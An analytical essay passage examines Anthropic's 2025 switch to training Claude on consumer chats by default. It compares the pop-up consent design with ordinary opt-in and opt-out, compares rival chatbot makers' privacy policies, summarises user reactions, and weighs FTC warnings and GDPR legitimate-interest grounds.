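Anthropic's announcement described the choice in words that suggest an opt-in. Anthropic wrote that it would keep data for five years "if you allow us" to train on it, and that users who "do not choose to provide" their data would stay on the 30-day period. But its privacy policy, like the consumer terms, permits training "unless you opt out". ConductAtlas' *AI Model Training Using Inputs and Outputs* recorded this clause as still in force in spring 2026. Wheeler classified the change as a move to opt-out.

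The procedure had something of both. The table compares it with an ordinary opt-in and an ordinary opt-out.

| What the user does | Ordinary opt-in | Ordinary opt-out | Anthropic's pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the notice | No training | Training | No training, but no access to Claude after 8 October |
| Accepts the terms and leaves the switch alone | No training | Training | Training |
| Accepts the terms and moves the switch | Training | No training | No training |

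Anthropic's method differs from an ordinary opt-out only in the first row, and after the deadline nobody could stay in the situation that row describes and keep using Claude. Wheeler's label is therefore the better one, although it leaves out that Anthropic made everyone go through the screen before it used their chats.

Specialists have also confused "opt-in" and "opt-out". *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of chatbot makers' privacy policies, describes the change correctly in its main text but wrongly describes it in a footnote as a move from opt-out to opt-in.

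### Was it "explicit permission"?

In June 2024 Anthropic promised not to train its generative models on users' data without their "explicit permission". Did users give that permission by pressing "Accept" when the switch allowing training was on by default?

There is a reasonable case that Anthropic put the choice fairly. It did not train on anyone's ordinary chats under the new terms until that person had pressed a button on a screen that disclosed this use. Refusing took one extra tap, and users who refused kept access to Claude. Anthropic also emailed users about the change. According to MediaPost, it told them in the email that it would exclude their data from future training if they changed the setting, deleted chats or deleted their account. When Anthropic extended the deadline, a spokesperson told WIRED that this was to give users more time.

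Pressing "Accept" was an unclear sign of consent because it both accepted the new terms and, unless the user changed the switch, allowed training. One user might read every line, like the idea of improving Claude and press the button. Another might see a heading about terms, take it for the usual legal notice and press it too. Only the first has given permission for training in any ordinary sense, but Anthropic's record of the two presses is identical. Anthropic could have told them apart by leaving the switch unset until the user chose a side, or by offering two buttons of equal size. The second user can correct the mistake later, but only for training runs that have not yet begun.

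The pop-up collected explicit permission from some users and mere acceptance from others, and Anthropic treated both as permission. That falls short of the 2024 promise as most people would have understood it. Anthropic was entitled to change its policy on future chats as long as it told users, which it did, so the stronger complaint is that the training switch was preset to on.

King and colleagues, who did not analyse the pop-up, argue that few people opt out without a clear prompt or an easy way to refuse. Anthropic made refusing easy. It also prompted users, but the pop-up presented the terms in large print and mentioned training in small print.

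### What users said

Comments in programmers' online discussions show what worried some users, though they cannot show how most users felt. Several commenters said they had paid for Claude because they believed Anthropic left their data alone, and some of them were cancelling or considering it. One had bought a year's subscription about three weeks before the notice appeared. Many disliked the five-year storage more than the training.

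The most interesting worry came from people with unpublished work. A researcher described discussing a new idea with Claude, which might later suggest it to a stranger, who would publish it in good faith. Others replied that a single conversation would hardly affect a model trained on so much text, and that an idea has to be common before a model repeats it. That reply is too confident, because models can memorise rare passages. King and colleagues note that language models are known to memorise and repeat personal data from their training sets. The risk for any one chat is probably small, but nobody in the discussion could quantify it, and a person with a valuable secret has little reason to take it.

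Some commenters also defended Anthropic. One would have preferred the setting to be off by default, but thanked the company for making existing users choose when it could have begun training on the chats of anyone who missed the notice. Another was annoyed that coding agents kept repeating mistakes he had already corrected, and was surprised that Anthropic had waited so long to train on chats. Others pointed out that training would not teach Claude his particular habits. A third commenter wanted companies to use more of his data and complained that they always assumed he wanted them to use less.

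Anthropic has kept the opt-out through both 2026 revisions of its privacy policy, although some predicted that the company would eventually remove it.

### Normal practice, or a broken distinction?

BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* found the change less surprising than Anthropic's having held back for so long, because OpenAI and Google already had the same setting on by default. The commentator Shelly Palmer, in *Anthropic's privacy pivot*, called it a "stunning reversal" by a company that had been the privacy-first alternative to ChatGPT. Both descriptions are accurate, since Anthropic gave up something that had set it apart when it adopted the industry's usual practice.

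Anthropic lost standing on privacy in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which outside experts grade the leading AI companies. In the summer 2025 edition, the institute wrote that Anthropic "excelled in privacy by not training on user data". By December it listed the shift to training by default among the company's "areas of deterioration". The damage was limited, however, and Anthropic still had the best grade in every category, including a C+ for current harms, which covers user privacy.

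King and colleagues give the fullest comparison with rivals. They collected 28 documents from six American developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: the main privacy policies, the policies linked from them, and the help pages that users could reach from the chatbots. They read the documents by hand and sorted the provisions into categories drawn mainly from the principles of California's privacy law. A second team member checked each person's work. They did not use language models because they did not trust the models to be accurate enough.

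The table gives their findings for consumer accounts in 2025.

| Developer and chatbot | Trained on chats by default | Offered an opt-out | Kept chats indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nova) | Probably | Not specified | Yes |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes, after the change | Yes | No |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes | Yes, but perhaps not a clear one | No |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
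| Microsoft (Copilot) | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

King and colleagues based their entry for Amazon on a notice in the Nova chat window about keeping interactions to improve "our services, including AI models", because Amazon's written policies did not cover training. For Google, they record an opt-out in their table but write in the text that the company did not share a clear way to opt out. BGR told its readers they could opt out of Gemini's training.

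The study's main finding was that all six companies appeared to train on chats by default. When the team collected the policies in May 2025, Anthropic still required users to opt in and would have been the one exception. The team updated Anthropic's entry before publication to reflect the new policy. The team calls the change an "abandonment of opt-in" and recommends that lawmakers require opt-in for everyone.

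Anthropic compared well on some other points. Four of the six companies appeared to include children's chats in training, whereas Anthropic did not accept users under 18, though it did not check ages at sign-up. It also limited storage to five years, which is still a long time.

King and colleagues also criticise what they call a two-tiered system, in which businesses get privacy by default and the public has to ask for it. Palmer made the same complaint. King and colleagues describe the favoured group as "paying customers", but this does not quite fit Claude, because Pro and Max subscribers also pay and they got the same preset switch as people on the free plan.

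Training on chats was not quite universal either. The study mentions that Apple does not use its users' data to train its AI systems and that Proton keeps no logs of chats with its assistant. What BGR called "usual behavior" was the practice of the largest chatbot makers. A person who had picked Claude for its privacy could still find alternatives, though perhaps less capable ones.

The study also says that companies often put important details in help pages outside the main policy, where consumers are unlikely to find them. This criticism applies fairly strongly to Anthropic. Tao and colleagues, who collected privacy documents from 11 AI companies up to August 2025, counted 24 relevant help articles from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. More articles can mean more openness, but a Claude user who wants to know what happens to a resumed or deleted chat has to read several of them, and the pop-up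 could fit almost none of this information.

The coverage exaggerated in one respect, by calling the change quiet, when Anthropic had put a notice in front of every existing user and blocked those who had not answered by the deadline. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), a summary of the study from the institute where King works, calls the change "quiet", and Palmer wrote that the company had "quietly dropped a bombshell". Loizos fairly pointed out that Anthropic gave the update little prominence on its press page. Anthropic's default has remained well known since. In April 2026 the University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* (2026) was still warning readers that Claude trained on their conversations unless they opted out.

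### The regulators

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had issued two relevant warnings before Anthropic changed its policy. *Need A Reminder About AI Privacy Compliance?* (2024), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, dates the first to 9 January 2024. The FTC told companies that sell access to AI models to keep their privacy promises wherever they had made them, including in promotional material. It also warned them against placing key disclosures behind hyperlinks, in legalese or in fine print, as MediaPost reported in *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*.

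Loizos quoted the fine-print warning in connection with Anthropic, though it only partly fits. The line about training was in smaller print than the heading, but Anthropic wrote it in plain English and put it on the same screen as the button.

The second warning, posted on the FTC's *Technology Blog* in February 2024, was closer to Anthropic's situation. FTC staff wrote that a company might act unfairly or deceptively if it loosened its data practices, for example to allow AI training, and told consumers only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. They cited a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, the maker of the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products, which had changed its policy so that it could share customers' data, and a more recent case involving a genetic testing company. The FTC said neither company had notified customers or obtained their consent.

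Anthropic made the change openly and, for the most part, not retroactively, because old chats stayed out of training unless the user returned to them. Training on resumed chats is harder to defend. If Anthropic uses the whole conversation, it includes messages that the person wrote under the earlier promise. Anthropic can answer that the person had accepted the new terms by then, but that answer depends on what "Accept" meant.

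European law is stricter about consent. The Decoder argued that preset boxes do not count as valid consent under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and expected regulators to take an interest. That argument is sound for a company that relies on consent, but Wheeler noticed that Anthropic invoked a "legitimate interest" in making sure that AI has a positive impact on society. This ground does not require consent, but the company has to show that people's rights do not outweigh its interest. People can also object, which is roughly what the training setting lets them do.

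That makes The Decoder's case weaker than it looks, but it doesn't prove Anthropic right. King and colleagues found that every company in their study that mentioned the GDPR claimed legitimate interests, and they warn that a business reason alone is not enough. A European regulator would probably ask whether Anthropic needed this much personal conversation for its purpose, and whether users could understand what Anthropic was asking them.

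No regulator's inquiry or formal complaint over Anthropic's change is known, but a regulator has raised similar questions about another AI developer. In April 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into the use of European users' public posts on X to train the Grok models, including whether this was lawful and transparent. Conversations with a chatbot are usually far more private than posts on X.
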